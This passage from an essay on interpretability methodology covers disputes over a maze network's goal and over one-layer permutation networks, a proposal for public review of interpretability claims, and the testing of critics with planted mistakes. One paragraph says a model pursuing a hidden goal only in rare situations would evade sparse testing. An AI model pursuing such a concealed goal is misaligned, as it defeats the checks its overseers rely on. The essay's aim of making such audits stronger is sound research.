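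The third interpreter could now commit to a prediction between 9% and 29% for the fourth test's far mazes, and concede that her reading was wrong if the result were 60%. "It seeks cheese" implies little change between the two kinds of maze, so the same experiment would test that reading too.

Mini and colleagues have not made such a commitment. They warn against relying on the size of these coefficients and trust their signs more, but the signs also vary somewhat across networks. In three of the thirteen networks, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had no weight, and in one it had the opposite sign.

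### Twenty months over one hidden layer

Interpretability has had one unplanned contest between rival readings, and Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use it in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* to argue that the field needs a better way of checking its results. The rival readings were of networks with a single hidden layer, trained to combine permutations, or reorderings of a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. The network receives two of them and must output the result of applying one after the other.

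In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that the network represents permutations as matrices and in effect multiplies them. Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and concluded instead that the neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that put a particular object in a particular place. On their reading, the network combines enough of this information to identify the answer. They describe the two conclusions as "completely different" and say that working out why took extensive effort.

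In October 2024, twenty months after the first paper, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues published the third, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of learned vectors, a structure that both earlier teams had overlooked. This structure connects the matrices of the first account with the groups of the second, and they call it a step towards unifying the two.

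Wu and colleagues also changed how to judge an explanation. They turned it into a computer program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network, rather than asking whether it looked right. A good explanation should let the program prove this without trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations. The program based on their own explanation ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. Their own guarantee was weaker for the other 55% of networks, so their explanation may be incomplete there too.

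Lan and colleagues write that the first two papers were both partly correct but not comparable, because their methods differed. Everyone agreed on what the task was and disagreed about how the network does it. In a dispute over a goal, the interpreters would also disagree about what the task was.

They propose continuous public review. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts, partial results and criticisms on a shared platform at any time after a paper appears. The community would draw guidelines from these posts, and software would trace each claim back to its assumptions and warn readers if one of them turned out to be false. Much of this criticism already exists, but it is scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. Criticism of a claim about a model's goals would be more useful if anyone who looked up the claim also found the criticism.

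Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no users yet. They suggest public portfolios of reviews as a reward, because researchers gain little prestige from checking small parts of other people's papers. They also worry that a study which passes a checklist may look more rigorous than it is. A platform also cannot make researchers study a network that someone else has already explained. The conflict over permutations came to light because a second team chose to do so.

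### What a failed attack is worth

The first two teams disagreed about almost everything and still missed the same structure. Rivals who share tools and assumptions can also miss the same things. If both sides in the maze contest studied the same eleven channels, neither would find a goal that the network represents elsewhere. Nor would they look for a third goal if both assumed it was either the cheese or the corner. The rules should at least allow the contest to conclude that all the proposed readings are wrong.

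A losing side can also repair its reading. Suppose the mouse does ignore cheese that is far from the corner. The cheese advocate can reply that the network saw cheese only near the corner during training and never learned to recognise it well elsewhere. That reply is plausible and should be allowed, but it implies that a probe should locate the cheese less accurately far from the corner. She should have to register that prediction and test it before she can defend her reading again.

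When only one critic tests an explanation, the main uncertainty is how hard she tried to break it. If the explanation fails on one input in 10,000, a critic who tries 1,000 random inputs has less than a 10% chance of seeing it fail. She would need to try about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. A model that pursued a hidden goal only in rare situations would be hard to catch for the same reason. A clever search would find failures faster, but readers would then need to know how clever it was. A proof over every input would remove this uncertainty, though 14,400 pairs of permutations are far fewer than the possible inputs to a language model.

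Critics could be tested the same way as auditors. An organiser would give a critic several explanations, some containing a deliberate mistake, such as leaving out a component that matters only for romantic objects. The critic's failure to break the real explanation is fairly good evidence for it if she finds most of these mistakes within a fixed budget of time and computing, but hardly any evidence if she finds none.
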